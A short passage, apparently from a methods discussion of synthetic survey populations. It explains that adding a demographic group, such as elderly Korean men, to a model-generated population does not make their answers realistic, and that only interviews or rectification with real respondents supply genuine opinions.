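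| Interviews | Yes, if the researchers recruit members of the group |

Adding a group doesn't ensure that its members answer realistically. A program can add any number of 95-year-old men to the synthetic Korean population, but their opinions will still come from what the model associates with men of that age. Only interviews and rectification use new answers from real people, and they help with these men only if the researchers question real men of that age.
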